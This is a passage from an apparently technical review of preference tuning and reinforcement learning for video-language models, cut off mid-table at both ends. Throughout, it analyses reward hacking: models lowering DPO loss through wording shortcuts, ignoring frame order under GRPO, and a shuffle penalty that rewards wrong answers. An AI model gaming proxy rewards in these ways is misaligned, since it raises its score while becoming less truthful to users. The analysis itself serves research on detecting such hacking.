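| LLaVA-OneVision | 7B → 72B | 55.2 → 57.6 | 44.1 → 40.9 |
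| InternVL3 | 8B → 78B | 57.3 → 58.0 | 48.2 → 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B → 72B | 54.6 → 53.3 | 37.5 → 48.4 |

Larger models were more accurate overall in four of the five families. Qwen2.5-VL got worse only because its accuracy on safety questions fell from 80.1 to 44.7 per cent. As they grew, LLaVA-Critic and LLaVA-OneVision became less accurate on short perception questions, which are among the most direct tests of whether a judge has understood the video. On Wei and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3-VL gained 1.5 points going from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 gained 2.2 going from 8 to 38 billion.

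Training on suitable comparisons raised scores far more than increasing model size did. VideoDRM's base model scored 52.4 per cent, which rose to 62.5 after training on 35,000 video pairs and to 63.8 after training on a further 210,000 image pairs. Wei and colleagues labelled the video pairs by checking final answers against an answer key, so they didn't need captions as a substitute for the footage. This restricts the training data to questions with a known answer, and it doesn't help much with open descriptions, where developers most need a judge.

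More frames can improve a judge. LLaVA-Critic-72B rose from 52.0 per cent with one frame to 63.0 per cent with 64, so it uses more than one moment of the video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, scored 6 points lower on safety questions with 64 frames than with 2.

All these tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they measure how often a judge is wrong but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit its errors. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true quality fell. The same may not hold for visual models. In LLaVA-RLHF, moving from a 7- to a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's quality rating by 5.6 points but did not reduce its hallucinations.

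Caption-based labels have also been reused beyond the model they were made for. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) evaluates reward models on 3,000 examples from ShareGPTVideo, the dataset released with LLaVA-Hound, and describes the dataset's preferences as human. In LLaVA-Hound's pipeline, ChatGPT produced the preferences using a caption, without seeing the video. A high score on those examples therefore shows agreement with ChatGPT's caption-based judgments.

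## Preference pairs that can be told apart without the video

Even if every label in a preference dataset is right, the pairs may teach a model nothing about video. If the rejected answers share a pattern of wording, a model can lower its DPO loss by recognising them from the text alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*mDPO*, 2024) identified this problem in still-image models and call it an unconditional preference, because it doesn't depend on the visual input. Developers of video models have since proposed several remedies.

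### How the loss falls without the video

Written out for a video v and a question q, the margin between the two implicit rewards is:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid v,q)}$$

The video appears in all four probabilities, so the model seems to need it. But suppose that training only multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the text:

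$$\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,e^{s(q,y)/\beta}}{Z(v,q)}$$

Here s is a score for the wording of the answer. The rescaling term Z cancels, as in the derivation of DPO, and the margin becomes:

$$m = s(q,y_w) - s(q,y_l)$$

When the two responses in a pair can be told apart without the video, training can lower the loss just by learning to prefer certain words. The model keeps its existing visual skills, because the reference probabilities still depend on the video, but it gains a bias towards some kinds of text.

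In an invented set of 100 pairs, 90 have the phrase "the video does not show" only in the rejected answer, and the other 10 differ in a detail visible in the footage. If β = 0.1 and training makes any answer with the phrase 1,000 times less likely relative to other answers, the margin is 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69, on the 90 pairs and zero on the other 10. The average loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.435 without any use of the video. If the model also used the video to separate the last 10 pairs by the same margin, the loss would fall only to 0.406.

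Someone then asks this model what colour the cat is in a video that has no cat. Before training, it correctly replied "the video does not show a cat" 60 per cent of the time and invented a colour the other 40 per cent. After training, it gives the correct reply about 0.15 per cent of the time. This is reward hacking, even though all 100 labels were right, because the proxy reward has risen while the model has become less truthful.

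### The diagnosis in still images

To test whether DPO needs the visual input, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0, a 3-billion-parameter image model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test also used for LLaVA-RLHF, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

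This suggests that the benefit of these pairs came from their text. The experiment removed images from the preference data, so it does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers questions. The benefit was also slight. Ordinary DPO had raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale that goes up to 6, and the benchmark is small.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the text stays the same and the image changes. The original image $m_w$ should make the preferred answer more likely than an altered image $m_l$ does:

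$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

If training raises the probability of the answer by the same factor with the original image and the altered one, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at log 2. The altered image is a random crop covering less than 20 per cent of the original. An unrelated image worked less well, probably because it was too easy to tell from the original.

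mDPO also includes an anchor, a separate term that pushes the preferred answer to become more likely than it was under the reference model. The ablation on Bunny separates the two additions:

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 2.11 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 |
| DPO with anchor only | 2.36 | 0.53 |
| DPO with image pairs only | 2.50 | 0.48 |
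| mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 |

The image pairs help more than the anchor, and combining them helps more than the sum of their separate gains. The effect was smaller on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, where DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14 and mDPO raised it to 2.39.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on Bunny comes from one category, questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model can't answer these questions well by trusting the text, so this is where mDPO should help, but the category has only 12 questions. The model also seems to have become more cautious. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of objects that Bunny's descriptions covered fell from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent, so some of the reduction in false statements may come from mentioning fewer objects.

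### Ranking answers by measured error

*PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "image-unconditional reward hacking". Its remedy, also for still images, uses tasks where software can measure how wrong an answer is. For locating an object, the score is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For reading text, the score comes from the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's transcript into the correct one.

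The model writes 20 answers to each question, and PerPO trains on the whole ranking instead of a single pair. Write $g_i$ for the measured quality of answer i. Each pair of answers in which i is better than j receives the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(g_i-g_j)^\gamma}{\sum_{g_k>g_l}(g_k-g_l)^\gamma}$$

and the loss is the weighted sum of the usual DPO terms. If three boxes have overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and γ is 1, the comparison between the best and worst boxes gets half of the total weight and each of the others gets a quarter. Zhu and colleagues obtained their best results with γ = 0.5, which makes the weights more even.

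A bounding box is a set of coordinates, so a model can't use length or a confident tone to identify the better answer. It might still do better than chance without the image if, for instance, objects in the training set tend to be near the centre.

DPO raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy on RefCOCOg, a test of locating objects from a description, from 49.3 to 55.1 per cent, while PerPO raised it to 59.6 per cent. Both methods learned from the same measured scores, but DPO used only the best and worst answer to each question. PerPO's extra gain therefore comes from ranking and weighting more answers, and doesn't measure how much removing clues in the wording helps.

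Zhu and colleagues also compared the two methods with and without image input on RefCOCOg and on LLaVA-W, a test of general image questions. PerPO's advantage was larger with the image, and they concluded that it depends more on visual information. This result was almost bound to happen on RefCOCOg, because finding an object without the image is guesswork, so any method that improves accuracy with the image will widen the gap between accuracy with and without it. LLaVA-W is a better test of their conclusion, because a model can do better on it from text alone.

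### Pairs made by withholding frames

Temporal Preference Optimization (TPO) makes the two answers differ by controlling which frames the model receives. In *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a video segment, caption its frames with an image model, and have GPT-4o-mini write questions from the captions. The video model then produces the preferred answer from the relevant frames, and the rejected answer from either frames elsewhere in the video or only some of the relevant ones.

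GPT-4o-mini next removes pairs in which the preferred answer looks wrong or the rejected one looks better. It reads the captions and answers but not the frames, so caption errors can affect the pairs here too. This filter accounts for more than half of the improvement on each of three benchmarks. On Video-MME, for example, training raised LongVA-7B's score from 52.6 to 53.6 without the filter and to 55.1 with it.

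Withholding frames is a sensible way to produce answers that lack evidence, but it can also affect how those answers are worded. A model given irrelevant frames may well reply that the video contains no relevant information. If many rejected answers say this, the model can learn from DPO to avoid such replies without learning to find the evidence. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is how much sales increased at certain Dunkin' Donuts shops. The original LongVA answers that the video gives no figure, while the trained model correctly answers 29 per cent. It can't have guessed that figure from the question, so it must have used the frame. But the training could have improved its ability to find the text on screen or just made it less likely to decline to answer.

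The effect of extra frames is stronger evidence that TPO changed how the model uses video. On MLVU, the original LongVA does worse with 128 frames than with 64, while the trained version continues to improve. This suggests that preference training can remove a case of inverse scaling in frames. Yu and colleagues' experiments with trajectory data lacked such a matched comparison. Li and colleagues also inserted images into a three-hour video and asked about them. The trained model answered better across different lengths and positions, but the test had only five questions.

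The mixture of rejected answers also mattered, though it is hard to explain why. When equal shares came from irrelevant and incomplete frames, the model scored 61.7 on MLVU. With only one type or the other, it scored 58.7 or 58.5, about the same as the untrained model's 58.8. The two types may teach different skills, but chance differences between training runs could also explain part of such a sharp peak.

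### Changing the video and keeping the answer

*PaMi-VDPO* applies the idea behind mDPO's image pairs to video. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, begin with a simpler method, VDPO, which takes an ordinary question and reference answer and alters the clip. The loss rewards the model for finding the answer y more likely with the original video $v_w$ than with the altered one $v_l$:

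$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(v_w,q,y) - \hat r_\theta(v_l,q,y)\big)$$

Both sides have the same words, so nothing in the text can distinguish them. The method also needs no preference labels. The hard part is choosing an alteration that makes the answer wrong, or at least less well supported.

Ding and colleagues tried cropping the frames, shuffling or reversing them, changing the sampling rate, and substituting another clip from the same long video or one from a different video. Clips from unrelated videos taught the model little, because it quickly learned to tell them from the originals. Alterations that kept the clip similar reduced hallucinations more but made training unstable. Using another clip from the same video improved scores on the hallucination tests by 3.5 points and lowered the average on general tests by 1.1.

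Ding and colleagues attribute the instability to false rejections. Reversing the clip of the falling tower of blocks makes the original answer to "What happened first?" wrong. The answer to "What colour are the blocks?" stays correct, yet the loss still lowers its probability. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o pick out 3,000 questions about time and trained on shuffled versions of those clips. This reduced hallucinations without harming general performance. Doing the same with 3,000 randomly chosen questions harmed general performance and made the loss less stable. This is good evidence that the alteration has to fit the question.

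PaMi-VDPO avoids having to sort the questions in advance. It makes several altered clips for each one and gives more weight to those that change the model's output most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PaMi}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(v_w,q,y) - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat r_\theta(v_i,q,y)\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

The distance $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the original clip and for altered clip i. By default there are two altered clips, one with shuffled frames and one from another part of the same video. For the question about the colour of the blocks, shuffling might give a distance of 0.02 and a clip without the blocks 0.5, so the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62.

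The false rejection therefore keeps more than a third of the weight. This measure of divergence between two probability distributions can't exceed log 2, so with two clips the weights always lie between one third and two thirds, unless the software sums distances over many tokens. This may explain why the weighting has only a moderate effect. Equal weights improved the hallucination average by 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method, so having a second clip mattered more than how the clips were weighted.

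| Training of LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Supervised tuning | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| VDPO | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

All four trained versions used about 10,000 examples from the same source. Simple VDPO did no better than DPO on the hallucination tests and worse on the general ones, so making the text identical was not enough. VDPO improved accuracy on VideoHallucer's hallucination questions but lowered it on the basic questions from 84.1 to 75.5 per cent, which suggests the model became too ready to reject what it was asked about. PaMi-VDPO lowered accuracy on the basic questions only to 82.8 per cent.

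Using identical text in both halves of a pair prevents the model from relying on differences in wording, but it may instead rely on signs that the video was altered. Shuffled frames jump abruptly between scenes, and cropped frames look enlarged. A model could learn to give any answer a lower probability when it detects such signs, without checking the answer against the events in the video.

### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

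DPO has a related weakness, called likelihood displacement, that can appear even when the video is needed to tell the answers apart. DPO's loss depends on the difference between two rewards, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of "A dog knocks over the tower" by 10 and that of "A cat knocks over the tower" by 30. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. But the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, such as "The tower is still standing", which are not included in the loss. In text models, researchers have linked this effect to limited model capacity and to conflicting updates from different tokens and examples.

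Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a steeper fall in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B than in Llama3-8B-Instruct, a text model, and attributed this in *LeanPO* to the redundancy and complexity of video. However, the two models differ in more than their input, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of video. Training the same video model on the same pairs with and without frames would have been more informative.

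mDPO deals with displacement through its anchor. LeanPO instead drops the reference model and defines the reward as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r(v,q,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid v,q,y_{<i})$$

The probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is then $\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, where γ sets a minimum margin. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, the reward of the preferred answer is much more stable than under DPO. The formula does not guarantee this, because it still depends on a difference, and both averages could fall together without changing the margin.

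The method also generates pairs in a new way. To produce the preferred answer, the model answers with the reference answer as a hint, then revises its reply to include more of the reference's information. The same model produces the rejected answer from an altered video, without the hint. Wang and colleagues wanted preferred answers that were accurate and natural for the model, because the original reference answers had the lowest probability of all the types they compared.

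Their comparison of methods lets readers separate the effect of the pairs from that of the new reward. SimPO, an earlier method for text models, also works without a reference model.

| Training of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Video-MME | DREAM-1K (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO on LLaVA-Hound's pairs | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| DPO on LeanPO's pairs | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| SimPO on LeanPO's pairs | 42.6 | 26.1 |
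| Full LeanPO | 43.6 | 26.5 |

The new pairs seem to matter more than the fix for displacement. DPO on these pairs gets three quarters of LeanPO's gain on Video-MME and nearly all of its gain on DREAM-1K. The SimPO scores are identical to those of LeanPO without both the revision step and label smoothing (an adjustment for noisy pairs), so the two set-ups may be the same. If they are, the new reward adds only 0.2 points on Video-MME and lowers the MLVU score from 44.2 to 40.8, though the full method scores 45.1.

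Label smoothing adds 0.4 points on Video-MME. Wang and colleagues want it to soften the labels of pairs in which the supposedly better answer has the lower reward, but their published formula softens the labels of pairs in which the better answer already has a much higher reward.

LeanPO's pairs may also be easy to separate by wording. LeanPO prompts the model to revise and enrich its answer, which could make preferred answers longer or more detailed. Almost all the preferred answers have a higher reward than the rejected ones before training, so training mostly widens an existing margin.

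The results on stronger models are mixed. LeanPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Video-MME from 58.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.8 for DPO, but it raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score only from 59.4 to 59.9.

### Testing whether the gains depend on the video

The clearest check is to train a second model on the same pairs with the visual input removed, which is how the problem was exposed in images. If a video model scored 52 before training, 55 after normal training and 54.5 after training with blank frames, five sixths of its improvement would not depend on the video. The check need not take much compute, since TPO's training took about four hours on eight GPUs.

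None of the three video methods included this test in its main experiments, so unconditional preference has been measured in an image model but is only a plausible explanation for weak results from DPO in video. A test that needs even less compute would be to train a text classifier on the answers alone. If it could pick the preferred answer in 90 per cent of new pairs, developers would know that the pairs had a shortcut before they trained a video model on them. In PaMi-VDPO, both sides of a pair have the same answer, so the classifier could do no better than chance.

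Gains on ordinary benchmarks are weak substitutes for these tests. Models can answer many Video-MME questions from the text alone, as the frame-count experiments showed, so an improvement of two or three points could come from better guesses. VideoHallucer is more informative because some of its items ask the same question about two different videos. In one item, a box is metal in one video and fabric in the other. A model that ignores the video can't get both right, so PaMi-VDPO's gain on VideoHallucer is better evidence of visual grounding than its gain on ordinary benchmarks.

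Benchmark gains can also vary with the testing set-up. Li and colleagues report that TPO raised LLaVA-Video-7B from 63.3 to 65.6 on Video-MME, but *LeanPO* reports 59.1 for the TPO version and 59.4 for the original model. Differences in settings such as the number of frames could explain the lower scores, but a real improvement in how a model uses video should persist across such changes.

### More preference data

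TPO provides the most detailed figures on the amount of preference data for video. They come from LongVA-7B:

| Preference pairs | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| 2,000 | 52.5 | 57.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 53.7 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 10,000 | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Scores on all three benchmarks rose with the number of pairs, although training on the smallest set left the model a point below its starting score on MLVU. The larger sets also meant more training, since one pass at 64 pairs per update gives about 31 updates for 2,000 pairs and about 156 for 10,000. Training on the smallest set for five passes would show whether the gains came from new pairs or just from more updates.

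Larger sets of a different kind did not bring the same benefit. LongVA scored 53.6 on Video-MME after DPO on LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs, and 53.7 after DPO on a smaller collection that Li and colleagues built themselves and labelled with the same method. In Ding and colleagues' tests, PaMi-VDPO improved less with the videos and answers from LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs than with 10,000 ordinary training examples. They suspect that the LLaVA-Hound data overlapped with what their model had already learned. LeanPO's average on Video-MME, however, generally rose as its preference set grew.

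The image experiments suggest why the type of preference pair may matter more than the number. On MMHal-Bench, ordinary DPO did not improve with more data, whereas mDPO did. If a text clue is enough to separate most pairs, adding more pairs with the same clue does little to train the model to use the image. PerPO had the clearest negative result. As its training set of object-location questions grew, the model became better at locating objects but worse on LLaVA-W's general questions, and 3,000 samples gave the best balance. The decline on LLaVA-W is inverse scaling with training data, most likely caused by specialisation in a narrow task.

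Wei and colleagues' 2026 video judge, VideoDRM, improved only slightly when they added a much larger set of image pairs. But none of the video experiments shows a general decline from adding more preference pairs of the same kind. All the policies in these experiments have about 7 billion parameters, so the results also don't show whether larger models learn text shortcuts more readily.

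## Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to stop using frame order

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use fixed preference pairs, so a model cannot learn to tell them apart by their wording. However, a correct answer still earns the full reward no matter how the model reached it. Zekun Xu's preprint *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* tests one model at many points during this kind of training to see whether its answers depend on frame order.

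### The visual-hacking score

Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with GRPO, leaving the vision encoder fixed. The test set has 640 five-option questions from NExT-QA, a benchmark of web videos, and does not overlap with the training data. The questions ask about the order or progress of events. The model answers each one twice, once with the frames in their original order and once with the same frames shuffled. The visual-hacking score (VHS) is the share of the n answers that stay the same:

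$$\text{VHS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{shuffled}} = \hat y_i^{\text{original}}\big]$$

A model that ignored the video would score 1, because the question is the same both times and decoding is deterministic. A model that chose at random would score about 0.2.

When only correct, well-formatted answers were rewarded, the score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until roughly step 16, then climbed to 0.91 by about step 24 and levelled off. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps and reached 0.90. The increase is about 90 of the 640 questions, too many to attribute to sampling noise. Xu interprets it as the model suddenly forming a visual shortcut, after which it no longer watches the video.

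Shuffling leaves every frame in the input, so the visual-hacking score can show that an answer doesn't depend on frame order, but not that the model has stopped using the frames. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, point out that visible changes of state can reveal the original order even after shuffling. In the clip of the tower of blocks, anyone given the shuffled frames could tell that the girl built the tower before the dog knocked it down. A model that worked this out would be right to keep its answer, but doing so would raise its visual-hacking score.

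Before the score jumped, about three quarters of the answers already stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, so training mostly strengthened an existing tendency to ignore frame order.

Growing confidence could explain much of the rise. Suppose a model is sure of 55 answers out of 100 because of what it sees in individual frames, whatever their order, and shuffling changes half of the other 45. Its score is 0.775. If training makes it sure of 80 answers this way, and shuffling still changes half of the rest, the score rises to 0.90. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Xu's jump with a model that treats frame order exactly as before and has only become better at reading individual frames. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) shows from GRPO's gradient that rewarding answers concentrates the model's probability on fewer outputs, which would make shuffling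 less likely to change its answers. Xu reports accuracy after the score levelled off but not before the rise, so readers can't check how much of the jump came from better answers.

### A penalty for unchanged answers

To suppress the shortcut, Xu subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h$$

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for a well-formatted one. The term h is 1 when the answer is correct and also stays the same after shuffling, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu compared three strengths, using one random seed:

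| λ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Xu notes that raising the penalty from its weakest to its strongest setting lowered the visual-hacking score by 0.43, but also lowered accuracy by 0.27. He interprets the lost accuracy as the part that the shortcut had inflated, and the remaining accuracy as largely based on the video.

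The same figures can be rearranged to show where the lost answers went. Each cell gives a percentage of the test questions:

| λ | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 47 | 14 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 38 | 17 | 10 | 35 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of questions that the model answers correctly whether or not the frames are shuffled falls by 40 points. The share it answers correctly only when the frames are in order rises by 13 points, and the share it gets wrong with the frames in order rises by 27. The penalty may have taught the model to use frame order on some questions, but most of the fall in the score comes from questions that the model now gets wrong even with the frames in order. More than two thirds of the correct answers at λ = 2 still don't change when the frames are shuffled.

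The penalised models may have become worse than the untrained one. Sadhu and Cooper measured 70.7 per cent accuracy for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 temporal questions from NExT-QA. Their questions and frame settings differ from Xu's, so the comparison is rough, but the penalised models' scores of 61 and 55 per cent are well below that figure.

### How the penalty pays for mistakes

The reward formula gives the model a reason to make such mistakes. A well-formatted answer earns the following:

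| Answer to the original video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, and stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the question about the tower clip is "What colour are the blocks?" At λ = 1, a model that correctly answers "red" for both versions gets a reward of 0. If it answers "blue" for the original instead, it gets a reward of 0.1.

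GRPO's rescaling magnifies this small difference. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the original clip, six right and two wrong, and always answers correctly on the shuffled clip. The right answers to the original clip earn 0 and the wrong ones 0.1, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each right one −0.58. In the earlier example, with two right answers and six wrong ones, the right answers got +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training here pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

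A model can also get the penalised reward by guessing. If it picks among five options at random, it is right 20 per cent of the time, and both right and unchanged only 4 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.24 at λ = 1 and 0.20 at λ = 2. On Xu's test questions, the trained models would receive about 0.18 and −0.17, assuming perfect formatting. Both would receive more by ignoring the video and guessing, so longer training could well reduce accuracy further.

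As with PaMi-VDPO's altered clips, a model could also learn to detect the shuffling and switch to another option whenever it does. It would then earn the full reward for every question it gets right on the original clip, without understanding the order of events. Or it could give the right answer only to the shuffled version. At λ = 2, accuracy could be as high as 73 per cent on the shuffled videos, against 55 per cent on the originals, if every wrong answer that changed when the frames were shuffled became right. The preprint doesn't report accuracy on the shuffled videos, which would help to show whether this happened. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Video-R1's shuffled-frame bonus as going only to correct answers, so a mistake never earns more than a right answer.

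The penalty would make more sense if shuffling the frames removed the answer to every training question. Xu describes the test questions as temporal but does not give the share of training questions that depend on frame order. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how often the penalty corrected a shortcut and how often it punished a sound answer.

### Early and late penalties

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. He copied the model at three points in the unpenalised run and trained each copy for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The copy from before the jump reached a score of 0.60. The copy from the middle of the jump declined only to between 0.74 and 0.78, and the copy from after the jump stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty prevents the shortcut when applied early but has much less effect when applied late.

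One of Xu's other runs is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The λ = 1 run had the penalty from its first step, earlier than any of the three copies, yet its score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. The early copy differs from that run mainly because it first trained briefly without the penalty, which seems unlikely to have protected it. Variation between runs could be about as large as the effect of timing, and Xu trained only one copy from each point.

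The recovery of the λ = 1 run also means that a high score can be reversed. That run had 150 steps to bring its score down, three times as many as the late copy, so the late copy might have kept improving with more training. Xu compares the slow recovery to hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, but only as an analogy. To establish hysteresis, he would have to raise and then lower the penalty within a run and check whether the score followed a different path back.

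GRPO itself could make a late penalty slow to take effect. Once the model is confident, all eight answers to a question may be correct and unchanged. At λ = 1 they would all earn 0, so the model would learn nothing from that question. This would make any settled habit hard to change, whether or not it was a shortcut.

The repeated runs cover only the initial rise. The second seed ran for 80 steps without a penalty, compared with 500 for the main run, and the penalised runs have no second seed. Xu describes the work as a case study of one model and one kind of penalty, and does not claim that the timing or size of the effects will be the same elsewhere.

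### Tests with shuffled and missing video

Removing the frames completely is a more direct test of whether a model uses the video. Sadhu and Cooper did this before and after GRPO training, and also tested the models with ordered and shuffled frames. They trained four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, for 1,200 steps on questions from CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. The main test has 105 questions about what would have happened if something had been different. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy changed as follows:

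| Input | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered frames | 37.1 | 41.9 |
| Shuffled frames | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| No frames | 17.1 | 27.6 |

The largest gain came without any video. It was also the only gain distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.9 to 20.6 points, compared with −5.6 to 15.1 for ordered frames. The model began below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options and ended close to it, so it may simply have learned to pick an option in the required format when it had no video. Sadhu and Cooper list formatting as one possible cause, along with answer habits and reasoning from the text.

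The results varied across the other models. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 19.0 points with ordered frames and 20.0 without frames. Gemma-3-12B gained 22.9 points with ordered frames and 5.7 without frames, so most of its improvement seems to have depended on the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15.2 points without frames and lost 2.9 with ordered frames.

Frame order made little difference to accuracy in any of these models. Across all test sets and checkpoints, 38 of the 41 intervals for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero, although Qwen3-VL-4B did gain such an advantage on CLEVRER. A model can't lose much sensitivity to order if it had hardly any to begin with. These results don't directly contradict Xu's, because Sadhu and Cooper measured the net change in accuracy. If shuffling corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same, but Xu's score counts up to 20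 changed answers.

A later experiment compared GRPO with supervised tuning on questions with a single correct option, with three seeds per method. GRPO scored 3.89 points lower with ordered frames. It also gained 2.78 points less from frame order, but the interval for that difference (−6.60 to 0.87) includes zero. This is the closest available test of whether reinforcement learning in particular weakens the use of frame order, and the result is inconclusive.

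Even without training of this kind, models can also answer from the wording of a question instead of the video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) asked models about the first and last actions in blank videos and found that 68.6 to 74.2 per cent of the errors were answers that the wording made plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 9.3 per cent of ten-second blank videos correctly and 1.0 per cent of 45-second ones. The tests don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so they indicate how common this behaviour is but not what causes it.

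### Whether verifiable rewards prevent hacking

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *Find, Fix, Reason* that a reward of 1 for matching the answer key and 0 otherwise "minimizes reward hacking". Pan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that GRPO makes hallucination worse by reinforcing plausible answers that have no visual basis. Both groups present these views as background to their methods, not as experimental results.

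They are partly talking about different failures. Huang and colleagues have a good case on length and confident tone, because learned judges may favour them and an answer key gives no credit for either. But the key still rewards shortcuts such as the last-frame answer in the tower example.

Huang and colleagues' own method also misses shortcuts that lead to correct answers. When the model answers wrongly, a larger teacher model points it to relevant parts of the video, and the model tries again. Huang and colleagues intend this to suppress misleading shortcuts, but the teacher acts only after a wrong answer, so a correct answer from a shortcut is used for training without correction.

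The answer key can be faulty too, as in Sadhu and Cooper's original training set. Many CLEVRER questions have several correct options, but the conversion software kept only the last correct one as the key. Of the 300 test questions produced this way, 195 had more than one correct option, and the key was D in 52 per cent of cases. A model trained on such a key can gain reward by favouring later options and loses reward for choosing an earlier option that is also correct.

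This might help explain why Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse on real videos after training on the converted CLEVRER questions alone. Its score fell from 70.7 to 44.0 per cent on temporal NExT-QA questions and from 62.1 to 36.9 per cent on a selection from MVBench. The key can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-4B had the same training and improved on both. Adding real-video questions from NExT-QA to the 8B model's training reduced its drop on MVBench to 2.3 points. The narrowness of the synthetic data may therefore have done more harm than the reward rule.

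### Image models trained or tested without images

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing visual input in more detail, using still images. In *Thinking with Deltas*, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical image questions, then replaced the test images with plain black or white ones. After GRPO training, the replacement lowered the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks only from 62.0 to 59.8 per cent. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it sometimes raised accuracy. On MathVista, which includes charts and diagrams, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rewards had turned the models into "blind reasoners".

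They did not report how the untrained model performs with blank images, so their experiment can't show that training caused the problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, provide that baseline for the same model, trained on geometry problems and tested on four benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Real images (%) | Blank images (%) | Change (points) |
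|---|---|---|---|
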